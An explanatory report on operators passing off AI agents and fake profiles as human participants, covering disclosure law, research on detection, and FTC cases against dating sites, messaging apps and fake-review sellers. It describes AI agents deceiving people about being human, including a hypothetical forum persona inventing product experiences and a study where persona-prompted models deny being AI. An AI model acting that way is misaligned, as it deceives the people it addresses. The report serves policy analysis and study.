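# Detecting and deterring operators who pass off AI agents as human participants

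## What does it mean to pass off an AI agent as a human participant?

An operator passes off an AI agent as a human participant by letting it take part in a conversation, market or public debate where the other people assume they are dealing with a person, and not telling them otherwise. Similar deceptions were common long before language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Walt Whitman reviewed his own books under false names, companies had staff pose as satisfied customers, and cheap scripts inflated follower counts. The following invented example makes it easier to see which of these practices a given rule covers.

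A small marketing firm working for the maker of a rain jacket builds an AI agent, gives it a goal and the biography of an invented hillwalker, and leaves it running on a hillwalking forum under the name fellside_jen. The agent recommends the jacket, and another member asks whether the seams last. Within the hour it replies, as Jen, that hers leaked at the left shoulder after two wet weeks in Scotland, that the maker replaced it, and that she would buy it again. Over the following months it commiserates with other members about knees, argues about walking poles, and mentions the jacket in perhaps one post out of fifteen.

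The marketing firm is the *operator*, the person or organisation that runs an account or agent and decides how it presents itself. The account is a *bot*, meaning any automated account, whether a simple script or a language model controls it. California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) similarly defines a bot as an automated online account on which all or substantially all of the posts and actions do not come from a person. Jen is also a *sockpuppet*, a false identity that hides who is speaking, and would be one even if an intern wrote every post. A pseudonym alone does not make a sockpuppet. A real hillwalker who posts as Jen so that her employer won't find her is still the independent customer she appears to be.

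An *AI agent* is a program built on a language model that acts over several steps, such as posting, replying, buying or answering surveys. Definitions vary, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, does not settle on one. To be included, a product had to work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things outside the chat window, and handle vague instructions across different tasks. The Jen program does one job on one forum and might fail the last requirement, but it would still be an agent in the sense that matters to the other hillwalkers.

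An AI agent on a forum is an *undisclosed AI agent* if people there would assume it is human and nobody has told them otherwise. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) describes Reddit's "Bottiquette", a home-made code of conduct that asks developers to put the word "bot" in the username. The Reddit account haiku_robot is fully automated, but it doesn't deceive people because its username identifies it as a bot.

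### Who runs the agent, and on whose platform

The legal position changes if the forum's owner runs Jen's account to make a quiet site look busy and sell memberships. Jen is then a *house fake*, a fake user created by a platform to influence its own customers. Fake dating profiles are a familiar example. The owner writes the rules, keeps the server logs and takes the money, so the party with the best evidence has a strong reason to withhold it. But there is only one party to pursue, and the people it deceived were paying it directly.

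In the original version, an outside firm runs Jen on someone else's forum, and the forum's owner is partly a victim and partly responsible for policing the forum. Lawmakers have been reluctant to put the disclosure duty on that owner. The California Legislature stated that its bill imposes no duty on the service providers of online platforms. EU law distinguishes the *provider*, who develops an AI system or puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act, a platform that merely passes on other people's AI content is not a deployer, though other EU law may still bind it. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine falls on the provider, which here is probably the marketing firm, since it built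 the program and put it into service. The jacket's maker may have no duty under these rules, because the Commission does not consider a company a deployer if it hires an advertising agency and takes no part in deciding how the agency uses AI.

A customer's own agent is a different matter. Suppose a real forum member asks her AI assistant to find her a second-hand jacket, and the assistant questions sellers and haggles through her account. The customer is real, but the sellers don't know that software is writing to them. Some companies see nothing to disclose here. Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, argues that assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch web pages for a user, and so need not obey the files in which websites tell automated visitors to keep out. The European Commission takes nearly the opposite view of agents that deal with people. It says providers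 must design them to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting, so that the other side can tell who authorized them and who is responsible for the result. At the end of 2025, however, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of the 30 agents they studied. Some of those agents may still disclose that they are AI, but a seller can't rely on it.

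### What the deception changes for the other side

Passing off an AI agent as human most clearly affects whether people buy. *Machines vs. Humans* (2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When customers were told before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. The calls were tightly structured and predate the current generation of AI, and people have since had years of everyday experience with chatbots, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a forum in 2026. Still, the customers treated the caller's identity as relevant to the purchase, and the lost sales explain why an operator would rather not disclose it.

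Readers also use identity to decide whom to believe. Jen's post about the shoulder seam is useful to them only because it seems to come from someone who got wet. Identity also affects whom people will talk to. Oda and colleagues selected 2,442 Reddit posts and comments and gave most of them a one-dollar award from either an apparently human account or an obvious bot. Recipients were significantly more likely to write back to the apparently human account. But the awards did not make them post more, whichever account sent them, and lottery prizes from the bot seem to have discouraged people slightly. An award from a stranger is a weak form of influence, and Oda and colleagues doubt that people would be as resilient to schemes that simulate human conversation.

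An operator who can run one Jen can also run forty, and if all forty pose as hillwalkers who like the same jacket, their posts look like a consensus. Making a paid or centrally run campaign look like independent support from many people is called *astroturfing*. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) forecast that coordinated agents could infiltrate communities and fabricate agreement efficiently. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some laboratory evidence on the mechanism in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. They had mixed groups of people and agents describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds, with random partners who saw each other's wording afterwards. When agents made up a third of the group, they supplied 60.7% of the words in the final shared vocabulary. When they made up three quarters, the group agreed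 strongly but adopted the agents' terms, with "triangle" and "square" replacing words like "rabbit" and "sit".

People in these groups at first resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, but accepted it as it came closer to the group norm. People have little at stake in how they describe a shape, and their political opinions are presumably harder to change. Still, being suspicious of individual speakers seems to offer limited protection once most of the group appear to talk the same way.

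### Why language models matter

Before language models, fake accounts were cheap as long as they didn't have to hold a conversation. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, told Congress in 2020 that anyone could easily buy social media bots on an open market. Such bots could inflate a follower count, but it took a person to answer a stranger's question and remember the answer three weeks later.

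Organised fraud shows most clearly how many people this kind of deception required. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations, in which workers befriend victims online for weeks before steering them into fake investments. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff only made contact and built trust by text. Many were trafficking victims. The workers followed playbooks, and one recalled that "we just had to copy and paste".

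The same researchers then tested whether a program could do that work. For a week, 22 participants chatted with two partners they believed to be human, one of whom was actually an AI agent. They trusted the agent more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The exact size of that gap means little with only 22 participants. It matters more that the agent kept up with the human operators for seven days, because long, varied conversation used to require paid staff. An operator without chat staff also has no offices to raid and fewer former employees who might talk.

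### Finding the account, proving the deception, naming the operator

Anyone who wants to act against fellside_jen, such as a moderator, a regulator or a rival jacket maker, has to find the account, show that it is not what it claims to be, and identify the operator. They can succeed at one of these steps and still fail at the next.

Other members are unlikely to detect an undisclosed AI agent. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into small text-chat groups, many of which included undisclosed AI teammates, and afterwards asked them which teammates were human and which were AI. Participants labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the humans as AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who knew more about AI did no better. People relied on speed, fluency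 and whether messages felt scripted, which had little to do with who was actually an AI. Software could distinguish AI from humans in the same conversations with high accuracy, but the researchers already knew which participants were AI, and a forum moderator would not.

If someone flags Jen anyway, the obvious way to confirm that Jen is an AI is to ask, but this works only if the operator lets Jen admit it. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including the now superseded GPT-4o, questions such as "Are you a human?" When told simply to be a helpful assistant, most models admitted to being AI almost every time. Giving a model a simple persona (a woman called Jane, aged 20) could bring the rate below 50%, and telling it never to admit to being AI brought the rate below 1.5% for every model.

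Technical traces are better evidence, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has pointed out that internet addresses, mouse movements and typing rhythm can mislead. They may cast suspicion on people who use privacy tools or who dictate because they cannot type.

The proof an accuser needs depends on which of Jen's claims they challenge. An invoice from the marketing firm to the jacket's maker would show that Jen is not an independent customer, whether a person or an AI wrote the posts. The California bill requires more proof. The accuser must show that the account is automated, that someone meant to mislead people about this, and that the purpose was to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or sway a vote.

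When a platform runs its own fake participants, an outsider who obtains the records can trace them directly to the platform. When an outside firm runs them, the trail goes from the account to the firm and then to its client, possibly through several countries. A customer's agent usually works from a real customer's account, so the operator is easy to identify once someone notices the agent, which is the hard part. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 products they examined looked to websites like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only seven published the stable identifiers that would let a site recognise them.

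### Uses that people defend

EU law exempts AI systems from disclosure when the law authorises their use for detecting or investigating crime. The European Commission gives an "AI-undercover agent" as an example. Public bodies other than the police can also rely on the exemption, provided that a law authorises the use and safeguards protect third parties. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still identify itself.

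Systems used only for research are also exempt, but the exemption expressly leaves ethical standards in force. Some questions are hard to study without concealment. Yan and colleagues, for example, could not have measured whether people notice an AI teammate if they had announced it. The main dispute is about consent. Yan's participants had at least joined a study, unlike the Reddit users who received awards from Oda and colleagues, though Oda's team had ethics approval and avoided politics and mental health. The University of Zurich's covert experiment with AI commenters on a Reddit debating forum drew a formal complaint from the moderators.

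Ghostwriting and accessibility tools raise the question of how much human involvement is enough. A hillwalker with a tremor may dictate a rough thought and let software phrase it, and few people would call the result a bot. EFF uses the word "centaur" for accounts that a person and a machine run together, and doubts that platforms can reliably sort them. The Commission says AI-written replies need no notice if people have properly reviewed them and sent them as the main party to the conversation. The mere possibility of human intervention does not count. An employee who clicks "approve" on two hundred of Jen's replies an hour has presumably not reviewed them properly, but it is hard to say at what speed she would pass. Jen would still be a sockpuppet even if the employee reviewed every reply carefully.

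The widest disagreement is about whether automation needs a label when nobody is selling anything. EFF fought an early draft of the California bill that covered all bots, arguing that bots often carry the speech of real people and that a general labelling duty would lead to demands that account holders prove they are human and give up their anonymity. Legislators narrowed the bill to sales and votes. The EU rule applies to conversational systems whatever their purpose, so unlike the California bill, it would cover an agent that only kept lonely people company. It makes an exception where it is obvious that the system is AI, which the Commission takes to mean "almost no doubt left".

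Gausen and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, a model must answer truthfully when someone sincerely asks whether it is human. It could otherwise keep up any persona, which leaves room for the role-play that many users of companion apps want. They concede that this rule does nothing for people who never think to ask, which would include nearly everyone on a forum about rain jackets.

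## What happened to companies that invented users to sell subscriptions?

The best-documented cases of companies inventing users are American and involve dating sites and anonymous messaging apps. Since 2014 the FTC has taken action against several companies that did this to sell subscriptions to real users. JDI Dating, Ashley Madison and NGL settled and paid between about $600,000 and $5 million each. A case against a fourth company, Sendit, was still open in early 2026.

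### A free account, an admirer and a bill

JDI Dating, an English company, ran 18 dating sites, including flirtcrowd.com and findmelove.com. The FTC (2014) described how visitors became paying customers when it announced its settlement with JDI, its first case against an online dating service. A visitor set up a free profile with photos and a few personal details, and immediately began receiving messages that appeared to come from nearby members who wanted to meet. To reply, the visitor had to buy a membership for $10 to $30 a month, generally for one to twelve months.

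Almost all of these messages came from profiles that JDI had made up and called "Virtual Cupids". One profile, quoted by the FTC, described HeidiHi from Arlington Heights as "curvy" and "easygoing", with a love of sporting events and time with her family.

JDI also made money after the first payment by renewing memberships automatically unless the customer cancelled at least 48 hours before the end of the term. It explained this only behind a "Terms and Conditions" link that customers did not have to open. The FTC alleged that when customers tried to cancel, JDI often ignored them, asked why they wanted to leave, or agreed to cancel and kept billing them. A single message from HeidiHi could therefore bring in money for months, even from a customer who had lost interest in her.

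The paywall also made such simple software sufficient, because it stopped the conversation just before a script would have had to answer a question. By the time a customer noticed that HeidiHi was a poor conversationalist, JDI had the card details. An operator with an AI agent could presumably keep some customers who would otherwise have left disappointed.

Anonymous messaging apps use a variation on the method. A teenager posts a link on Snapchat or Instagram inviting friends to respond to a prompt such as "ask me anything", and the app delivers the responses without names. The teenager can read them for free but has to pay for clues about who sent them. If the app's operator wrote the message, the clues are about a sender who doesn't exist.

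### When an invented admirer counts as deception

US law prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's standard test, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that a program rather than an employee wrote the messages. This makes its task easier than that of an accuser under the California bot bill, who has to prove both.

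JDI's messages meet the first condition by implication. A message from a nearby member who wants to meet you implies that the member exists, so JDI did not have to state that HeidiHi was real. On the second condition, the only disclosure JDI could have pointed to was a small "v" encircled by a "C" on the profile page. The FTC thought users were unlikely to see this icon, much less understand it, and a reasonable person would be very unlikely to read it as a sign that the profile was fake. The deception was clearly material, since customers were paying to reply to the messages.

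No court tested this reasoning because JDI settled, agreeing to pay $616,165 in redress. The company did not admit wrongdoing, according to the ABA Journal's *'Virtual cupids' duped dating website members, FTC suit says; company settles*.

### Ashley Madison

Ashley Madison is a dating site for people who want an affair. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), the FTC counted 18,981,464 US profiles created on the site since 2002, of which 15,790,849, or 83%, were male. Yet the site told new members that it had "thousands of women" in their city.

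AshleyMadison.com's staff made up part of the difference with fake accounts they called "engager profiles". In 2014, the site had 28,417 of these, all but three of them female. To attract customers, staff built the profiles from the details and photographs of real members who had not used their accounts for a year or more, presumably without those members' knowledge. According to *$17.5 Million Settlement with Owner of AshleyMadison.com* (2016), they sometimes cropped or hid the face in a photograph but left the body.

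There were 28,417 fake profiles, known as engagers, compared with almost 3.2 million female US profiles. A new customer's inbox could contain a much larger share of fakes than the membership list did, because a real profile can lie unused for years, while the engagers sent winks, automated replies and stock messages, including to members who had no credits and so could not write back. The FTC did not estimate the share in inboxes, and alleged only that "many" of the messages came from engagers. It also alleged that customers had no way to tell an engager from a real member. In many instances until April 2013, men bought full memberships to email and chat with women the staff had invented.

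The FTC (2016) announced a judgment of $8.75 million against the operators but suspended it, so they did not have to pay most of it. They paid $828,500 to the FTC and the same amount to 13 states and the District of Columbia. The total, about $1.66 million, was roughly 3.5% of the site's estimated US revenue for 2015. The operators would owe the full judgment if they were found to have misrepresented their finances, which suggests that they had said they could not pay it.

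The settlement for that sum covered the fake women, but also poor data security, an invented "Trusted Security Award", and a $19 "Full Delete" service that left customers' information on the company's systems. Fortune (2016) reported that the company, by then renamed Ruby, neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

### NGL and Sendit

NGL launched its anonymous messaging app in 2021 and at first attracted little interest. The FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney alleged that in 2022 the company began sending users computer-generated messages, such as "are you straight?" and "I know what you did", that seemed to come from people they knew. Beside each message was an advertisement for NGL Pro, which cost up to $9.99 a week and promised to identify the sender. Subscribers got the time of the message, the kind of phone the sender used and the sender's general location, but no name. When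 customers complained, NGL's executives dismissed them as "suckers". In 2024 the company and two co-founders agreed to pay $4.5 million for refunds and a $500,000 penalty.

The operators of Sendit, a rival app, allegedly ran the same business on a very large scale. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice, acting on a referral from the FTC, alleged that they sent fake messages at least about 279 million times between early 2021 and late 2024. They had just over 175 different messages and sent each one about 1.6 million times on average. The messages, which the operators called "engagement posts", included "I know what you did", "whos ur crush?" and "have you done drugs".

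Sendit had sued NGL in 2022 for copying its features, and Mobile Marketing Reads' *FTC targets Sendit app for alleged child data collection and deceptive practices* lists fake messages among those features. If that account is right, Sendit publicly objected to the copying of a practice that the government later tried to stop.

The Justice Department's evidence includes a test that an outsider can run without seeing any company records. A Sendit user shared a prompt privately, so that no contact or other real person could see it. The user still received messages, including one that complimented the user's smile. The user then bought the "Diamond Membership" to learn who had sent three of these messages, and got the same hint for each, that the sender was in Long Beach and had an iPhone. Only Sendit could have sent the messages, though their wording could not have proved them fake. The test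 works because Sendit's users control who sees the prompt, so it would not have worked on a dating site, where any stranger can write.

The Diamond Membership's hints were nearly as useless for messages from real friends, and Sendit generally charged another $29.99 to reveal the sender's name. The Justice Department said Sendit took in tens of millions of dollars from customers it had falsely promised identifying information.

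Sendit had several chances to stop sending fake messages. So many users complained and asked for refunds that Apple threatened in February 2022 to remove the app from its store. According to the complaint, the company's founder, Hunter Rice, falsely assured Apple that humans would send all messages. The FTC told the company in July 2023 that it was under investigation, but Sendit kept sending unlabelled fake messages for more than a year afterwards.

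These remain allegations. According to MLex's *Sendit messaging app moves to dismiss US FTC's COPPA lawsuit* (2026), Sendit's operators asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the FTC had copied allegations from its NGL case. They also argued that the FTC had not shown that Sendit sent fabricated messages to children under 13 to sell subscriptions, or that the company actually knew it was collecting data from children that young. The government can counter the point about knowledge with the more than 116,000 users who reported an age under 13 in 2022. Even if the operators' argument about children's privacy succeeds, it would not obviously defeat the claim that Sendit deceived older teenagers about who was writing to them. The FTC listed the case as pending in early 2026.

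### Match Group and other people's fakes

In 2019 the FTC sued Match Group, which owns Match.com, OkCupid and other large dating services. The case was about whether Match could use messages from fake accounts to sell subscriptions. The FTC did not accuse Match of creating the accounts, which belonged to outside fraudsters, many of them presumably looking for victims of romance scams.

When someone contacted a non-subscriber on Match.com, the company emailed the non-subscriber an advertisement with lines such as "Could he be the one?" Reading the message required a subscription. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Says Section 230 Immunity Bars Certain FTC False Advertising Claims* explains that the FTC objected that many of these contacts came from accounts Match had already flagged as likely fraudulent. Some new subscribers then encountered a scammer, and others found that the message was no longer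 available.

According to the FTC, Match's own analysis showed that people bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of such an advertisement between June 2016 and May 2018. Some of them might have subscribed that day anyway, so the figure may overstate how many subscriptions the fake messages prompted. A Match spokesperson accused the FTC of relying on "cherry-picked data", according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Key FTC Claims Against Match.com*.

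To a customer, this would have looked much like JDI's method. In both cases an admirer who did not exist wrote to a free member, and the company charged for the reply. The legal difference was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online platforms from liability for content their users create. In March 2022 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas relied on Section 230 to dismiss two of the FTC's counts, one about the advertisements and the other about exposing customers to fraud. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the FTC could not file them again. Later that year the judge dismissed the same two claims against a Match subsidiary, according to Mealey's *Judge Again Dismisses 2 FTC Claims Against Match* (2022).

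Judge Ed Kinkeade reasoned that subscribers write their own profiles and messages, so Match was "acting as a publisher of third-party generated content", as quoted in Global Dating Insights' *Match Group Avoid $844 Million Fine for Defrauding Customers*. This reasoning seems to fit the second count better than the first. A fraudster wrote the message, but Match wrote the email that presented it as a romantic opportunity, allegedly after flagging the account behind it. A court could hold Match responsible for its own advertisement without making it liable for what the fraudster wrote. The decision does not bind other courts, and another judge might make that distinction.

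Section 230 would have helped JDI or Ashley Madison much less, because their own staff created the fakes. It would presumably also be less help to a platform that runs its own AI agents as members. A platform that merely earns money from other people's undisclosed agents has a better defence, at least if the judge agrees with Kinkeade. Match was the only one of these cases in which a court ruled on the fake-message claims, and it ruled against the FTC.

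The FTC's *Match Group, Inc* records a $14 million settlement with Match in 2025. Under it, the company must stop misrepresenting its guarantees, stop locking customers out of accounts they have paid for, and make Match.com subscriptions simpler to cancel. None of this concerns fraudulent accounts. The settlement is easy to misread because summaries such as Inside Privacy's *FTC Secures $14 Million Settlement with Match Group Over Deceptive Subscription Practices* list the fake-message allegations first among those in the 2019 complaint, although the court had dismissed those claims three years before Match settled.

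### Why refunds depend on the billing terms

Kinkeade also barred the FTC from recovering the $844 million in losses it sought for Match's subscribers, because of a 2021 Supreme Court decision. *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* held that the FTC could not use Section 13(b) of its governing statute to make companies give money back. The FTC had relied on that provision against Ashley Madison in 2016. It now generally has to seek money under a specific rule, such as the one it has since adopted on fake reviews, under another statute, or through a slower procedure that begins before the agency itself.

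The Sendit complaint shows how the government has adapted. One count alleges that the fake messages were deceptive. Another alleges that they were unfair to children and teenagers, meaning that they caused substantial harm that users could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. But the government seeks civil penalties only under two other laws. One protects the data of children under 13. The other, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, requires sellers to disclose recurring charges clearly and get consent before billing. Sendit allegedly disclosed its weekly charge in tiny pale grey type under a large button.

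NGL's refunds also depended on how the company billed. According to the FTC, customers qualified if they paid for NGL Pro between January 2022 and July 2024 and experienced unauthorized charges. Someone who understood the weekly price and willingly paid it to identify an invented friend would not seem to qualify. A company that invented admirers but billed clearly would still be breaking the law, though the FTC would find it harder to make that company pay for a first offence. State authorities can still use their own consumer laws.

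### How the cases came to light

Without a hack, the men who paid to chat with Ashley Madison's fake profiles might never have learned they were fake. In July 2015 hackers demanded that the company close the site, and in August they published data on more than 36 million customers. A journalist then reported that the company had created fake women and bots to interact with male customers. A customer sued over what his complaint called "fembots", according to Kelley Drye's *Fembots and False Advertising*. Graham Cluley's *Fembots land Ashley Madison in hot water with the FTC* cites a later Reuters report that the FTC was investigating. The FTC said the practice had ended in August 2014, almost a year before the hack.

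Ordinary users of the messaging apps noticed first. They left angry reviews and asked for refunds, and some of Sendit's young customers called the fake messages "cruel" and "creepy". Fakes were easier to suspect on these apps than on a dating site, because users could ask their friends whether they had sent the messages. The FTC credited Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, and the campaigner Kristin Bride with "invaluable assistance" on NGL. Its announcement about JDI mentions no leak or informant.

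Europe has had at least one comparable case. In 2016 German prosecutors investigated the dating app Lovoo on suspicion that it had used fake profiles to sell paid features, after the computer magazine *c't* reported on leaked internal material. They treated the matter as possible criminal fraud, whereas the FTC's cases were all civil. The prosecutors later dropped the case in return for a payment.

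### What the companies had to do afterwards

The JDI order required the company to tell potential members clearly that they would receive messages from virtual profiles, not real people, but it did not ban those profiles. JDI could in principle have kept using the HeidiHi profile if it had labeled it plainly, though presumably few customers would have paid to reply.

Ashley Madison's operators had to stop misrepresenting who was writing to members, but their more detailed obligations concerned data. They had to set up a comprehensive security programme and have outside assessors check it. The FTC's announcement mentions no similar outside check on whether the women on the site were real, so a regulator who wanted to know would have had to ask the company or wait for another leak.

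NGL's settlement went further by barring the company from offering its app to anyone under 18, and barring both the company and its two co-founders from misrepresenting who sent a message on any app. Because the order names the founders, it would still apply to them if they closed NGL and started again under another name. The order also requires reminders about recurring charges and a simple way to cancel. Customers had until April 6, 2026 to claim refunds, which the FTC expected to pay later that year, about four years after NGL began sending the messages.

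## What happened to sellers and buyers of fake followers and fake reviews?

Devumi, a Colorado business, sold fake followers, likes and views on Twitter, YouTube, LinkedIn and other platforms to customers who wanted to look popular, whereas JDI, Ashley Madison and NGL used fake people to influence their own customers. According to The Star's *New York settles with sellers of fake online followers, likes* (2019), Devumi and its sister companies took in about $15 million from roughly 250,000 sales between 2015 and 2017, or about $60 a sale.

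The FTC later counted more than 58,000 Devumi orders for Twitter followers alone. Buyers included actors, athletes and musicians. They also included law firm partners, investment professionals and motivational speakers, whose potential clients might take a large following as a sign of competence. An NYU blog post cites reports that Devumi had at least 3.5 million automated accounts, thousands of which used the personal details of real people. Devumi presumably sold the same accounts many times.

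In January 2019 the attorneys general of New York and Florida announced settlements with Devumi. Proskauer's *In Groundbreaking Settlements, Attorneys General Find Fake Social Media Engagement Illegal* (2019) describes them as the first in the United States to find that selling fake engagement is illegal deception. New York relied on its consumer protection laws and, because of the stolen identities, on a criminal statute against impersonation. Devumi had misled the public about what was popular, as well as some of its own customers, who did not know their new followers were fake.

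Florida's terms dealt with bots more directly, barring Devumi from paid endorsements that would lead a reasonable consumer to believe that people ran the endorsing accounts when the accounts were bots. Neither state addressed whether Devumi's customers had broken the law by buying the followers.

Devumi paid New York $50,000, without admitting or denying wrongdoing, and agreed to pay Florida the same amount. In October 2019 the FTC obtained a $2.5 million judgment against Devumi's owner, German Calas, equal to the amount the business had allegedly paid him. The FTC agreed to suspend the rest once he paid $250,000, with $50,000 due immediately and $200,000 within a year, according to the law firm Finnegan. The NYU post mistakenly calls the settlement a "$2.5 million fine". If Calas paid every instalment, the three authorities received a total of $350,000, or about 2.3% of Devumi's revenue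 over those three years.

Devumi had closed by then, so the order's ban on selling social media influence mattered mainly because it also applied to Calas personally.

On the day it announced the Devumi settlement, the FTC also announced one with the cosmetics company Sunday Riley over fake reviews on the website of the beauty chain Sephora. The FTC alleged that managers, including Riley herself, had reviewed the company's products from fake accounts for almost two years. When Sephora removed some of the reviews, staff suspected that it had recognised their internet addresses, so the company got software to hide them. Riley emailed her staff telling each of them to create three accounts under different identities, always leave five stars, and "dislike" negative reviews until the site removed them, writing that this "directly translates into sales!!"

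The order required the company to stop misrepresenting who its reviewers were, but did not require it to pay anything. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. Riley's company could face a penalty, of up to $42,530 per violation, only if it later broke the order.

### A rule that makes the first offence expensive

The FTC can seek civil penalties from a business that knowingly breaks one of its formal rules, but generally not for a first violation of only the broad legal ban on deception. A rule also lets the FTC ask a federal court for refunds and penalties straight away. Without a rule, it must take the slow route to refunds that the AMG decision left open, which is to win an administrative case, wait out any appeal, and then prove in a separate federal lawsuit that the conduct was fraudulent or dishonest.

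The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), usually called the Consumer Review Rule, took effect on October 21, 2024. It bans businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience with it was, and from knowingly buying such reviews. It also covers several practices that involve real reviewers. For example, a business may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive, pass off a review site it controls as independent, or hide negative reviews while implying that it shows all or most reviews.

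The Rule has no separate section on AI-generated reviews, but the FTC says in a footnote that the Rule covers them and that it hopes to deter people from using AI to produce fakes cheaply and in large numbers. A review is fake if the reviewer or the experience is invented, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A customer who uses a chatbot to tidy up an honest review should therefore not be breaking the Rule.

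Trade associations objected that an early draft of the FTC's rule could outlaw satirical reviews, and the FTC realised that it might also ban "virtual influencers", computer-generated characters that companies use in advertising. The final version therefore applies only to material misrepresentations. A company can still use a cartoon or realistic virtual spokeswoman if it doesn't mislead people in a way that matters to them.

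The Rule also bans the kind of business Devumi ran. It defines fake indicators of social media influence to include followers, likes, views and comments generated by bots, by accounts that belong to no real person, or by accounts that use someone's details without consent. Both selling and buying them can be illegal, which settles the question that New York and Florida left open about Devumi's customers. But the indicators must misrepresent someone's influence or importance for a commercial purpose, so a teenager who buys followers to impress classmates is presumably not breaking the Rule. The FTC 

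did not extend the Rule to engagement that the public cannot see but that helps a platform's algorithm promote a post, as a consumer group had requested.

Several commenters wanted review platforms to check reviewers' identities or find and remove fake reviews, but the FTC considered this beyond the scope of the Rule. A shop or platform that only hosts reviews is not liable for fakes it did not write or buy, even if it invites customers to submit reviews and averages their star ratings. The FTC said platforms still have significant responsibility for fighting fakes, though it cannot enforce this under the Rule.

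### What the business must have known

The FTC doesn't have to prove what a business knew to show that it broke the Rule by writing or selling a fake review. A business that buys a fake review breaks the Rule only if it knew or should have known that the review was fake. The "knew or should have known" test also applies to people who buy or sell fake followers.

Under the "should have known" standard, a business does not have to investigate every reviewer. The FTC's staff give the example of a company that pays someone to generate reviews by handing out free samples. If the reviews appear before anyone could have tried the product, arrive in an unusual rush, or describe the wrong product, the company probably has to look into them. A careless supplier is more likely to leave these signs than a good AI agent, which an operator could tell to wait three weeks, space out its posts and describe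 the right product. The buyer could then plausibly claim it noticed nothing.

To get civil penalties for a violation of any part of the Rule, the FTC must also show that the business actually knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances fairly implied that it knew. Without that proof, the FTC can still seek compensation for customers' losses.

The maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation at the end of 2025, according to Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025). The figure is hard to interpret because courts decide what counts as one violation and can impose much less than the maximum. If each of Devumi's 58,000 Twitter orders had counted as a separate violation, the maximum would have been more than $3 billion, about 200 times what the business took in. A judge would presumably have imposed much less, but even a small fraction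 of that maximum would have exceeded the $250,000 Calas had to pay.

### The first cases under the Rule

The FTC took no public action under the Rule for 14 months. On December 22, 2025, it sent warning letters to ten companies, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* reports. The FTC did not name the companies. Seligman, in *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Companies*, notes that the published letter does not show what each company had done, though it gives examples such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. The FTC told each company that it had "reason to believe" the company was breaking or had broken the Rule, which, as Venable points out, is not a finding of liability.

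TruHeight was the first company to be publicly accused of something resembling the use of undisclosed AI agents. It sells supplements that are supposed to make children and teenagers taller. In April 2026 the FTC alleged that no reliable evidence showed the supplements work, and that the company relied on reviews by its own employees and vendors, or by customers who got a free product or discount for a five-star review. The employees had not based their reviews on using the products. One employee's testimonial described growth of twelve inches in six months, according to Mondaq's *It's a Tall Tale*.

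TruHeight also allegedly created bot profiles that looked like real social media users and used them to post software-generated comments on its own Facebook and Instagram pages. The FTC alleged that this broke the Rule. That allegation doesn't depend on whether the software was a language model or a list of stock phrases, because the supposed users didn't exist either way.

TruHeight and its two principals must pay $750,000 under the FTC's final order, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment*. The settlement also covered the health claims, so the sum is a poor guide to what they would have paid for the bots alone. Because the FTC settled the case through its own administrative process, no judge had to decide how many violations a page of fake comments contains.

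The case against Premium Home Service could give a judge that opportunity. The Justice Department and the Illinois attorney general sued the company and its owner on May 11, 2026, and Minnesota filed a similar lawsuit the same day. According to Inside Privacy, the complaint describes a home repair business with no repair technicians. The business allegedly created listings for fake local companies, each with an address and phone number near the customer. The complaint also alleges that the defendants, their employees and close relatives posted five-star reviews of these companies, using pictures of real people, and bought more fake reviews from others. When a customer called and paid, the business allegedly tried to find someone else to do the work, often without finding anyone qualified.

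If the allegations are true, these reviews did more damage than the ones for Riley's face creams. Someone who bought a face cream because of a fake review at least received it, whereas Premium Home Service's customers were relying on praise for companies that didn't exist. The complaint asks for civil penalties under the Rule and under a separate law against obtaining people's financial information by deception.

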